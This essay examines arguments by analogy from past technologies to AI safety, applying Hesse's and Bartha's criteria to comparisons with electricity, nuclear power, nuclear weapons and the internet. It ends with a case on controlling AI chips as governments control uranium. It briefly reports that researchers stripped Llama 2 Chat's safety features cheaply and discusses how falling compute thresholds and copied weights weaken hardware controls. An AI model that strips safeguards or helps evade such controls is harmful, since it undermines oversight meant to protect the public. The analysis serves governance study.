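# Arguments by analogy from past technologies to AI

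## What is an argument by analogy, and which ones are made about AI?

To argue by analogy is to infer from the ways two things are alike that they are also alike in a further way. Scientists, judges and ordinary people all reason this way. People often do so about AI because it is too new to have a long record of its own. They tend to compare it with older technologies that brought dangers, such as nuclear power, nuclear weapons, electricity and the internet. Some writers find these comparisons reassuring, while others find them alarming. Philosophers of science, especially Mary Hesse in the 1960s and Paul Bartha more recently, have developed standards for judging such arguments. For AI, these standards are especially relevant to how its differences from past technologies affect the inference that people can keep it safe. Some differences weaken that inference, some don't affect it, and some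 may even strengthen it.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, a recent essay for the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba compares AI to electricity. He recalls the Pearl Street power station, which began to light Manhattan in 1882. Electricity caused fires and public panic, and it killed workers and bystanders in cities across the country because the wiring lacked insulation and breakers. Some cities debated whether to abandon it. Instead, independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories began to test electrical products, industry agreed on standards such as the National Electrical Code, and today a child can safely flip a switch. Zaremba writes that AI is on the same trajectory and needs a "resilience ecosystem" of its own.

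That passage is mostly history, but it contains an argument. Electricity was a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries used it, and it brought serious dangers. AI is the same sort of technology. Testing and shared standards reduced the dangers of electricity, so they can reduce those of AI. The premises could be true and the conclusion false, since nothing guarantees that what worked for wiring will work for software. The premises can support the conclusion but not prove it, so evaluating the argument means finding out how strong that support is.

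### The parts of an analogy

Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has some further feature *Q*, so *T* also has *Q* or some similar feature *Q\**. The source is the better-known case, and the target is the case the conclusion is about. Including similar features matters for AI because nobody expects an electrical wiring code to apply to a language model, but people hope for something that would serve the same purpose.

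In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published an argument for life on other planets that is now a standard example in the literature. Reid observed that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures might inhabit them too. Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. Here is Reid's argument in that form, for the Earth and Mars, with a row added for a difference.

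| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Known difference | lies nearer the sun | lies farther from the sun |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

(The table is a modern one. Astronomers did not find the moons of Mars until 1877.)

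Each row of the table compares a feature of the Earth with a feature of Mars, and Hesse called these similarities and differences horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect the features of a single planet, which are listed in one column. If having a moon helps to make the Earth habitable, for example, that causal connection is a vertical relation within the source, and one can then ask whether the same connection exists on Mars. The table does not show vertical relations, so the reader has to supply them, and a long run of matching rows can hide the fact that nobody has done so.

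One way of sorting the rows goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about analogy in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that the source and target are known to share, here the orbit, moons, rotation and gravity. The negative analogy consists of the features in which they are known to differ, such as distance from the sun. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. For Reid, these included the Earth's liquid water and living creatures. The hypothetical analogy is the one feature in the neutral analogy that the argument concludes the target also has, which in Reid's case is life.

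Zaremba's comparison fits the same scheme, with electricity as the source and AI as the target. The positive analogy includes wide usefulness and early harm, and the hypothetical analogy is safety achieved through testing and standards. In his account, the testing bodies and the wiring code made electricity safe, which is a vertical relation. He also names speed as part of the negative analogy. He estimates that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have only years to do the same for AI.

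Noting the difference in speed does not settle whether it spoils the argument, as a legal example of Bartha's shows. In 1932 the House of Lords held the manufacturer of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail inside it. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would do harm, and the consumer had no opportunity to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle, by analogy, to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew of its defects. Overall similarity does not explain the different outcomes, since a lift is no more like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is. The workman's opportunity to examine the crane mattered because the original duty depended on the consumer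 having no such opportunity.

### What an analogy can claim

Reid's cautious phrase leaves open what he was claiming. Someone can use an analogy to argue that a conclusion is probable, or only that it deserves investigation.

Some analogies support firm predictions. Engineers can estimate the stresses in a planned structure by measuring the flow of water through a system of pipes built for the purpose, because the equations for the two have the same form. A measurement in the pipes gives a value for the structure, within the limits of the idealisation.

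Joseph Priestley's 1769 suggestion about electrical force is of the weaker kind. A hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and a hollow charged shell exerts no electrical influence on its interior either. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley proposed that electrical force does the same. He singled out one law from the many that the knowledge of his day allowed and gave a reason to take it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prima facie plausibility, meaning that a claim has enough initial support to deserve investigation, without any stated probability.

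A conclusion drawn by analogy still needs to be tested, even when the analogy is a good reason to take it seriously. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. This was a good reason to run further tests, and those tests, on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people, showed that it was an effective painkiller.

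Bartha recommends separating the claim that an idea is worth investigating from the claim that it is probably true, since philosophers have found it hard to translate the first into a probability. This distinction may explain why Reid's critics disagreed. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found his argument suggestive because it concludes so little, whereas John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. They can both be right if Stebbing was asking whether the idea was worth investigating and Mill was asking whether life on the planets was likely. The same distinction applies to the debate about AI. If licensing worked for another dangerous technology, it is easy to defend finding out whether it would work for AI, but much more support is needed to conclude that it will probably work and that development can go ahead.

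Other comparisons claim neither of these things and serve only to explain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, begins his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei compares the speed of AI to that of the hobbits and the speed of political institutions to Treebeard's. He supports this claim directly by noting that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. The claim would have just as much support without the scene, whereas an argument by analogy loses a premise when the comparison is removed.

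### Four arguments about AI

Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55 comparisons and groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. AI is compared to a brain, an alien, an animal, a slave, a judge, a societal pollutant, the new electricity, a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, and a "stochastic parrot" that matches patterns without understanding. Maas is mainly interested in how such metaphors influence policy, and he allows that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable to a purpose. An argument by analogy can be wrong, however, because its conclusion may be false or its premises may fail to support it. Only a few of the 55 comparisons name an earlier technology whose safety record could support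 a conclusion about the safety of AI, and the four arguments below are of this kind.

| Argument | Premise about the source | Premise about the likeness | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear power argument | Engineering and licensing made nuclear power, a hazardous technology, acceptably safe. | AI is also a hazardous technology, which engineers can improve and governments can license. | Engineering and licensing can make AI acceptably safe. |
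| The nuclear weapons argument | States have avoided nuclear catastrophe by deterrence and agreed limits. | Advanced AI also puts a catastrophic danger in the hands of rival states. | States can avoid catastrophe with AI by deterrence and agreed limits. |
| The electricity argument | Standards met the dangers of electricity as it spread. | AI is also a general-purpose technology that brings dangers as it spreads. | Standards will meet the dangers of AI as it spreads. |
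| The internet argument | Developers released the internet with faults and repaired them afterwards. | Developers also release AI with faults. | Developers can repair the faults of AI after release. |

The electricity argument makes the strongest claim of the four because its conclusion uses "will", while the other three use "can". People also use each source to warn about AI. These warnings have the same parts as the other arguments, so the same tests apply to them.

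Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, is a current proponent of the nuclear power argument. His *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* calls for control of AI on the model of nuclear technology, and contrasts the almost unregulated AI companies with civilian nuclear development, which takes place under an elaborate international regime. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, recommends some of the regulator's tools for the risks in which AI resembles nuclear technology. These tools are outside audits, incident reporting and safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Such proposals depend on the first premise in the table, because there would be little point in copying a regime that had failed. Amodei also wants mandatory testing, but he argues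 for it from cars, drugs and aircraft, and his model is the Federal Aviation Administration. He reserves the nuclear comparison for the possibility that the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. An analogy with reactors can also support an alarming conclusion if it starts from Chernobyl, where a state with plenty of nuclear engineers lost control of a reactor.

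The comparison with nuclear weapons is now the dominant one, according to Rebecca Gibbons in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Some writers find it reassuring, as in Maness's (2026) column *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*. Makrehchi writes that nuclear weapons put civilisation itself at risk, yet ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties, and he counts them among several historical upheavals that societies eventually learned to govern. He expects AI to be governable in its typical effects but leaves the extreme risks open. Public figures use the comparison both to reassure and to warn. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI, while Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as the Romanian news outlet Digi24 reported in *Bomba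 atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth argues that nuclear deterrence became stable during the Cold War because rivals who face each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate. He sees no such stability in AI, which he thinks is more like the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Kluth therefore agrees about the Cold War with the optimists who take comfort from it, but disagrees with them about whether AI resembles it in the way that matters.

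Zaremba makes the electricity argument, with a reservation. He writes that a good outcome "isn't guaranteed" and that no general-purpose technology ever made itself safe, so he is urging people to build safety standards, not predicting that they will appear. Makrehchi describes an outlook closer to that prediction, in which AI follows the path of steam and electricity, and institutions and regulation adapt slowly but eventually catch up. Zaremba's history can also be read as a warning, because electricity killed people before protections were in place, and making it safe took decades. If AI develops as fast as he thinks, much of the harm could come before the standards do.

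The internet argument has the least explicit defence. Zaremba lists the internet, fire and the printing press among technologies whose history shows what it takes to make a powerful invention safe, but he tells that history only for fire and electricity. The idea of repair after release comes from computer security, where publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because defenders can then patch it. Maas reports that people have used this comparison in debates over whether to release AI models that might be misused. He doubts that it carries over, since the weaknesses that AI exploits may lie in society, where patches can be costly or impossible. The internet's history can also support a pessimistic argument, because attackers exploited many of its faults before anyone repaired them.

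## Why is counting similarities not enough, and what does Hesse require?

One way to judge an argument by analogy is to count the known similarities and differences and see which are more numerous. John Stuart Mill turned this into a numerical rule. If two things agree in nine of ten known properties, he reasoned, there is a probability of 0.9 that the second has any other property of the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's only restriction was that people must already know a good deal about both things. A botanist could use the rule to predict the characteristics of a newly discovered plant, because botanists know so much about plants, but Reid could not use it for Mars.

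In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod put this kind of reasoning in mathematical form. He treated the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties, like balls drawn from an urn. A white ball stands for a property that the target shares, and a black ball for one that it lacks. If a proportion *p* of the balls are white and the draws are independent, the probability of drawing exactly nine white balls in ten is 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*). This is about 0.39 if nine-tenths of the balls are white, but only about 0.01 if half are. Drawing nine white balls in ten is therefore good evidence that most of the remaining balls are white too. Harrod argued that if the target shares most of the source's known properties, it probably shares most of the others as well, because it would be an odd coincidence if people had come to know only the shared ones.

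Counting similarities works only if there is a definite number of separate properties and the known ones are a random sample of them. Neither condition holds for the properties people mention when they compare AI with an earlier technology.

### Two lists for AI and electricity

A supporter of the electricity argument could write the list on the left below, and a critic the one on the right. Each entry fairly describes electricity, and the column beside it shows whether the same is true of AI.

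| Advocate's list for electricity | AI the same? | Critic's list for electricity | AI the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many industries use it | Yes | Many industries use it | Yes |
| It took decades to spread | No | It took decades to spread | No |
| Private companies supply much of it | Yes | Known equations predict its behaviour closely | No |
| It depends on large, costly plants | Yes | Nobody can copy it | No |
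| Suppliers charge by the amount used | Yes | Its direct dangers are shock and fire | No |
| Most users cannot explain how it works | Yes | A faulty wire endangers only what is near it | No |
| It did harm early on | Yes | It behaves the same way every year | No |
| It alarmed the public | Yes | It has no use of language | No |
| Governments debated restricting it | Yes | It cannot deceive anyone | No |
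| Independent bodies test it | Yes | It plays no part in its own design | No |

By Mill's rule, the advocate's list gives a probability of 0.9 that AI shares any further property of electricity, while the critic's list gives 0.1. Every entry on both lists can be true. Two entries appear on both, so combining the lists leaves 18 properties, of which AI shares nine, and the probability becomes 0.5. But "many industries use it" could just as well be five entries, for factories, hospitals, offices, farms and shops. AI would then share 13 of 22 properties, and the probability would rise to 0.59 even though nobody had learned anything new about AI or electricity.

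The example shows both standard objections to Mill and Harrod. First, properties have no natural count, so the ratio depends on how finely someone divides them. Second, the selection of properties is biased. Someone drawing from an urn can't see the balls, but someone presenting an analogy chooses which features to mention, usually with a conclusion in mind. Collecting features from both sides removes the most obvious bias, but it combines two selections that people made for opposite purposes, so the result still isn't a random sample.

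Even with a perfect count, the rule gives the same probability to every further property. Testing and standards made electricity much safer, but electricity killed people before those standards were in place. If the advocate's list gives a probability of 0.9 that standards will make AI safe, it gives the same probability that AI will kill people first. The list does not favour the reassuring conclusion over the alarming one, because the rule does not depend on how any of the ten properties is connected with safety.

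The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which the similarities are perfect but give no support to the conclusion. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (equal in length) among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan has the same colour as a second, the second has the same colour as the first, and if the second also has the same colour as a third, so does the first. Congruence between segments has all three of these properties. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that congruent segments are likely to occur in groups because swans of the same colour do. The shared properties are irrelevant to whether things occur in groups, so adding more of that kind would not help.

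### Shared structure

One response is to count only the similarities that form a connected system. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed this in 1983 in her structure-mapping theory, in which an analogy depends more on relations between things than on their features. Water and electric current are not much alike, but a difference in pressure causes water to flow through a pipe, just as a difference in voltage causes current to flow through a wire. The match includes both the flows and the causal relation that connects them to the differences in pressure and voltage. Gentner calls such a match systematic, and in her original theory, a more systematic match makes an inference more plausible.

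This explains why a long list of unconnected resemblances is unimpressive, but the degree of shared structure is still an unreliable measure of support. People can find abstract structure almost anywhere, as Achinstein's swan example shows, and a closer match can even make a conclusion less likely. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest by analogy that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold tends to prevent life, so ancient Mars was the more promising place for it despite the weaker match.

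The electricity argument has the same weakness. One can easily describe both technologies with the same causal chain, in which wide use leads to accidents, accidents to public alarm, alarm to standards, and standards to safety. The match is very systematic, but the last link is what the argument has to establish for AI.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, presents structure-mapping mainly as an account of how people make comparisons, and treats the evaluation of an inference as a separate step. The inference must fit the matched structure, it must not contradict what people already know about the target, and it should be relevant to their goal if they have one. Checking for contradictions requires facts about the target that no measure of structure can supply. Gentner also reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino that casts doubt on how people choose their comparisons. Participants had to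 write a persuasive analogy for a scenario that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, but only 30% did so when the resemblance lay in the plot alone. People who look for a precedent for AI may likewise think first of the technology that resembles it most obviously, whether or not it is the most instructive one.

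### Hesse's three conditions

In a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, Hesse set out three conditions that an argument by analogy must meet before its similarities, however many, give it any support. The source and the target must have observable similarities, which she called material analogy. The vertical relations must be causal. And no essential property or causal relation of the source can already be known to be missing from the target.

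Hesse contrasted material analogy with formal analogy, in which two systems share a mathematical form. For instance, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance (Ohm's law), and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant (Poiseuille's law). Material analogies do not depend on such laws. People noticed that an echo resembles a reflection long before they had a detailed theory of sound or light. Hesse thought that formal analogy alone was useless for prediction. One of her examples was an equation that describes both an elliptical membrane and an acrobat's balance, but provides no new information about acrobats.

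This condition is too strict for science. John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that it undervalues the fruitful comparison between gravity and electrical force, which rests on a shared mathematical law and guided Priestley. Mathematicians also reason by analogy about things nobody can observe. But AI and earlier technologies have many observable similarities, so nearly every argument comparing them meets the condition, and it does little to separate good arguments from bad ones.

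The causal condition rules out more. Hesse required the vertical relations in the source to be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense". She also required that there be no compelling reason to deny that relations of the same kind could hold in the target. This excludes the swan example, since the logical features the two relations share do not cause anything to gather in groups. It also removes some similarities from the advocate's list for electricity. Charging by the amount used did not make electricity safe, so it is irrelevant that many AI companies charge the same way. Independent testing probably did help make electricity safe, so it stays on the list. The advocate then has to explain how testing made wiring safer and whether it could do the same for a language model.

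The main objection to the causal condition is that people have argued well by analogy without knowing any cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, noise, and power to melt metals and kill animals. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment. Franklin knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and the attraction to points, but he knew that they regularly occurred together in the laboratory, and a strong correlation of that sort can support an analogy. His prediction rested on that correlation rather than on the number of shared features, so his argument did not depend on Mill's rule. Hesse's condition is better understood as requiring a reliable connection, of which a known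 cause is the clearest kind.

The word "causal" is ambiguous. Norton points out that Hesse listed several rival accounts of causation, including one on which a cause regularly accompanies its effect and another on which it actually produces the effect, and these accounts may disagree about some cases. He also shows that a causal connection does not guarantee a true conclusion. Sound and water waves both need a medium, and the medium is causally connected with the waves. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, which also behaves like a wave, needs a medium too, which they called the ether. The inference was reasonable given what they knew, but physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity.

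The condition about essential differences matters most for AI, and the standard illustration is the comparison of heat with a fluid. Heat moves from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid flows from higher pressure to lower, and the comparison was very useful to the physicists who developed the theory of heat conduction. But a central assumption of the theory of fluid flow is that fluid is conserved, meaning that the total amount stays the same. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, as it does in a steam engine, so heat is not conserved. For Hesse, this essential difference made the analogy unacceptable.

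Hesse never defined "essential". She suggested that a property is essential if it has a close causal connection with the known similarities, so whether it is essential depends on the two cases and not on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The heat example shows why this is unsatisfactory. Heat is not conserved, which rules out the conclusion that it is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. But an engineer may only want to know how the temperature varies along a metal bar with one end in boiling water and the other in ice. No heat turns into work in the bar, so as much heat flows out as flows in, and the comparison with a fluid still gives the right answer.

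A difference is essential or inessential only in relation to a particular conclusion. Rectangles and boxes, for example, differ in ways anyone would call essential, such as their number of dimensions. But a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and this is a good reason to suspect that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, which is true. In his own theory, Bartha tests for this by asking which features of the source the argument uses.

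Norton goes further and doubts that any general list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each refinement introduces another term, such as "causal" or "essential", that people must apply by intuition. In his view, a good analogy depends on a particular fact that is true of both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon grow and join the advancing edge of sunlight. He concluded that they were mountain tops, because mountains on Earth catch the light in the same way at dawn. His conclusion is supported by the fact that, on the moon as on Earth, sunlight travels in straight lines and opaque objects cast shadows. Once he had that fact, the general resemblance between the Earth and the moon added nothing. Norton therefore advises investigating the supposed common fact directly. Hesse's conditions can still guide which facts to look for, and the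 next example uses them in that way.

### Can governments control computing hardware as they control uranium?

Companies train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and some people in AI policy hope to limit dangerous AI by controlling those chips, much as governments limit nuclear weapons by controlling the material that goes into them. Several of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), all of which draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, take this approach. Hatz argues that the comparison can be valuable even where the two cases differ greatly, because people can take concepts from it, learn from past failures and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Those uses need little similarity, but the differences matter when someone argues by analogy that controls on chips can work because controls on uranium did.

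In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare AI chips with uranium in detail and acknowledge the comparison's limits. Uranium ore is mined and then enriched to raise the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Chips are fabricated, and developers then use them to train a model. Each stage involves something scarce and expensive that a government could monitor. The table puts their comparison into Hesse's form and spells out that the critical mass is stable and that uranium cannot be copied.

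| | Uranium (source) | Computing hardware (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | is a main input to nuclear weapons | is a main input to the most capable AI models |
| | requires a long and costly production process | requires a long and costly production process |
| | has a measurable quality (level of enrichment) | has a measurable quality (such as operations per watt) |
| | has both peaceful and dangerous uses | has both beneficial and dangerous uses |
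| Known differences | gives off radiation that inspectors can detect | gives off no such radiation |
| | has several suppliers for each item of related equipment | has a single supplier at some steps of production |
| | has a critical mass that physics fixes | has no fixed amount that yields a given capability |
| | cannot be copied | trains models that people can copy |
| Inferred similarity | controls have helped to keep nuclear weapons in few hands | controls may help to keep dangerous AI in few hands |

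The argument easily meets the requirement of observable similarities, although the rows match less neatly than they appear to. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is where processing happens, so it is more like a centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the uranium itself, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. On this reading, the trained model is the counterpart of enriched uranium.

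The causal condition is satisfied too, at least for the most advanced models. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because enriched uranium is so hard to produce and the alternative, plutonium, is also difficult to make. A government that controls enriched uranium therefore controls a step that almost nobody can avoid. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the resulting records, export controls and inspections for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, while acknowledging that North Korea got around them. Computing hardware plays a similar part in AI. Training frontier models often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, and developers have found that general performance improves predictably with more computing power. Whoever controls the chips can therefore influence who trains the most capable models.

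One known difference is that chips do not emit radiation, so inspectors cannot use some of the methods that trace nuclear material, and smuggled chips are harder to find at a port. This weakens one means of control but not the reason for control, because chips are no less necessary. Large data centres can also be detected by their power consumption, and manufacturers could put serial numbers on chips and enter them in a registry.

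The difference in the number of suppliers favours the argument. Each kind of nuclear-related equipment that an international group of exporting states controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the production of advanced chips depend on a single company. A government that wants to restrict chips therefore has fewer firms to deal with. Under Mill's rule, this difference would still count against the analogy, like any other.

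The critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, is a more serious matter. For a bare sphere of uranium-235 it is about 50 kilograms. Weapon designers can use less if they compress the metal or surround it with a neutron reflector. But the properties of the uranium nucleus limit how far they can reduce the amount, and further research will not make a bomb out of a few grams. Regulators can therefore estimate how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and the amount they use in that estimate changes little from decade to decade.

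AI has no such constant. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance every year, and that a dollar also buys more operations every year. Methods for splitting one training run among several smaller data centres could also make the run harder to detect. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and at early 2024 prices that much computing cost at least $100 million to rent. If, purely for illustration, the number of operations needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, well below the reporting limit. Even if the price of an operation stayed the same, the cost would fall from $100 million to about $3 million.

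A single threshold also doesn't suit every danger. The same order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A regulator would have to find a separate threshold for each dangerous capability and keep lowering it.

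Whether this difference is essential depends on the conclusion, as it did with heat. If the conclusion is that controls on hardware can keep a particular capability out of reach for good, the difference is essential, because the computation needed for any given capability falls over time, which removes the scarcity on which the controls rely. The analogy can still support the more limited conclusion that control of hardware affects who builds the most capable models, because the computation that developers use to reach the frontier has been rising. Sastry and colleagues say this depends on larger training runs continuing to bring better results. They also suggest that controls on chips may only delay the spread of a capability, in which case society would have to use that time to prepare.

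Copying could undermine even the conclusion that controls on chips delay the spread of AI capabilities. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model does. Anyone who obtains the weights of a powerful model can skip the expensive training and run the model, which takes far less computing power. They may also be able to change it. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had made public, for $200 and with a single chip. Someone with a leaked bomb design still has to obtain uranium, and stolen uranium can't be copied the way weights can. Hardware would still limit how many copies of a model could run at once, but controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability only as long as the weights of every model that has it remain secure.

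## What does Bartha require of an analogy?

Hesse's condition about essential differences is hard to apply because she gave no way to tell which differences are essential. Bartha proposed one in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. He begins with the vertical relation in the source, while other theories begin with horizontal relations and differ on which similarities to measure. Mill counted them all, Hesse insisted on observable ones, and Gentner looked for those that form a system. Under Bartha's theory, someone who compares AI with electricity should first explain what made electricity safe, because that explanation determines which similarities and differences matter. He calls it the articulation model because people must articulate the connection on which their argument depends.

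The model has two principles. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature being inferred. The second, potential for generalization, requires that there be no compelling reason to think the same kind of connection couldn't hold in the target. A critical difference is such a reason, because it means the target lacks something the connection in the source depends on.

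Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, applies both principles to the argument from rectangles to boxes. He starts with a proof that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals a constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). The area is largest where its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, equals zero, which is at *x* = *c*/2. Then *y* is also *c*/2, so the sides are equal.

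The proof relies on formulas for perimeter and area, the assumption that the perimeter stays the same, and a rule from calculus for finding a maximum. Bartha calls these critical factors, meaning features of the source that are essential to the prior association. Boxes have a counterpart for each: formulas for surface area and volume, a surface area that can stay the same while the shape changes, and a similar calculus rule for functions of two variables. (Two are enough because the surface area and two sides determine the third.) A box has six faces and a rectangle is a single face, but this difference is irrelevant because the number of faces plays no part in the proof.

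Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting the argument to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate has to set out the connection in the source, and the critic then looks for a critical factor that the target lacks. Pointing out a difference between the source and the target, such as that a box is not a rectangle, does not by itself count as an objection.

### Four kinds of prior association

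Bartha distinguishes four kinds of prior association: predictive, explanatory, functional and correlative. In a predictive argument, the shared features lead to the inferred one, as a cause leads to its effect. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, gives the example of beta-blockers. In animals, these drugs affect the heart rate by blocking adrenaline receptors. Adrenaline affects human and animal hearts in the same way, so beta-blockers should affect the human heart rate too.

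An explanatory argument goes in the opposite direction, from similar effects to similar causes. Priestley, for example, started from the absence of electrical force inside a hollow shell and inferred the law that would explain it.

A functional argument infers what something is for. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of old Moche clay pots in the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today mark their pots to show who owns them, so they can find their own work after sharing a kiln. By analogy, the old marks probably showed ownership too. In such cases the dependence goes both ways, because the marks identify the owner, and the need to identify the owner is the reason for making the marks.

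In a correlative argument, the features occur together but have no known causal connection. Franklin's argument about lightning relied on such a correlation among the properties of electrical fluid in the laboratory.

Different kinds of argument need different tests. Priestley had to show that an inverse-square law, if true of electricity, would produce zero force inside a charged shell, since otherwise the law would explain nothing. Demanding the equivalent for beta-blockers would make no sense, because anyone who already knew that blocking the receptors would slow a human heart would not need the comparison with animals. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, therefore looks for standards that fall between one rule for all analogies and Norton's view that each case depends on its own facts.

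The connection in a predictive or explanatory argument may be deductive, as in the proof about rectangles, or it may involve causes that make an outcome likely but not certain. Most arguments that AI can be kept safe are predictive and rest on the less certain kind of connection. Their premise is that something, such as licensing or shared standards, helped produce safety in the past, and their conclusion is that it could do the same for AI.

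### From plausible to strong

Bartha evaluates an argument in two stages. In the first, he checks whether the conclusion is prima facie plausible, which requires the argument to pass two tests. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, so that the positive analogy is relevant to the conclusion. There must also be no critical difference, meaning that no critical factor is known to be missing from the target.

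Suppose that safety in the source depended on four factors. If AI has two of them and nobody knows whether it has the other two, the argument passes. If AI turns out to lack one of the other two, the argument fails, even if AI resembles the source in many other ways.

The second stage concerns how strong the argument is. *The Material Theory of Induction* summarises Bartha's criteria as the strength of the prior association, the extent of the positive analogy, and whether other analogies support the same conclusion. Secondary features are relevant to the connection but not essential to it. The argument is stronger if the two cases share them and weaker if they don't, but a secondary difference alone can't defeat it.

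For predictive arguments based on probable causes, Bartha gives five determinants of plausibility. The case of beta-blockers can illustrate all of them.

1. **The strength of the prior association.** The more reliably the drugs slow the heart in animals, the more support the animal results give to the prediction for people.
2. **The extent of the correspondence.** The prediction becomes stronger as researchers find more of the relevant causes in people, such as the same receptors and the same response to adrenaline.
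3. **Other favourable analogies.** Success in dogs, rabbits and monkeys supports the prediction better than success in dogs alone.
4. **No competing analogy strong enough to defeat the argument.** If the drugs had failed in a species whose heart is especially like ours, that failure might outweigh success in several others.
5. **No counteracting cause strong enough to defeat the argument.** The human body might, for example, break the drug down before it reached the heart.

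An argument by analogy can hold despite competing analogies and counteracting causes. A drug may still slow the heart if the body breaks down a tenth of the dose, but not if it breaks down the whole dose. Anyone who names a factor that works against the conclusion therefore also has to estimate how strong it is. Bartha's criteria do not combine these estimates into a number, and analogies that support opposite conclusions are especially hard to weigh.

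### Meperidine and Mars

Schaumann's argument about meperidine shows how the model works when nobody knows all the causes. He was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, for their effect on spasms when he noticed that meperidine made mice curl their tails. Morphine produces both a curled tail and a narcotic effect. The curled tail does not cause the pain relief, so the prior association is best understood as a correlation. One possible explanation was that morphine's molecular structure produced both effects. Meperidine had a similar structure and produced one of the effects, and Schaumann knew of no critical difference between the two drugs. His conclusion that meperidine might also have a narcotic effect was therefore prima facie plausible.

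The argument was also fairly strong, because researchers had previously seen this effect only with morphine. If dozens of drugs that don't relieve pain had also curled the tails of mice, the curl would have been a poor sign of a painkiller.

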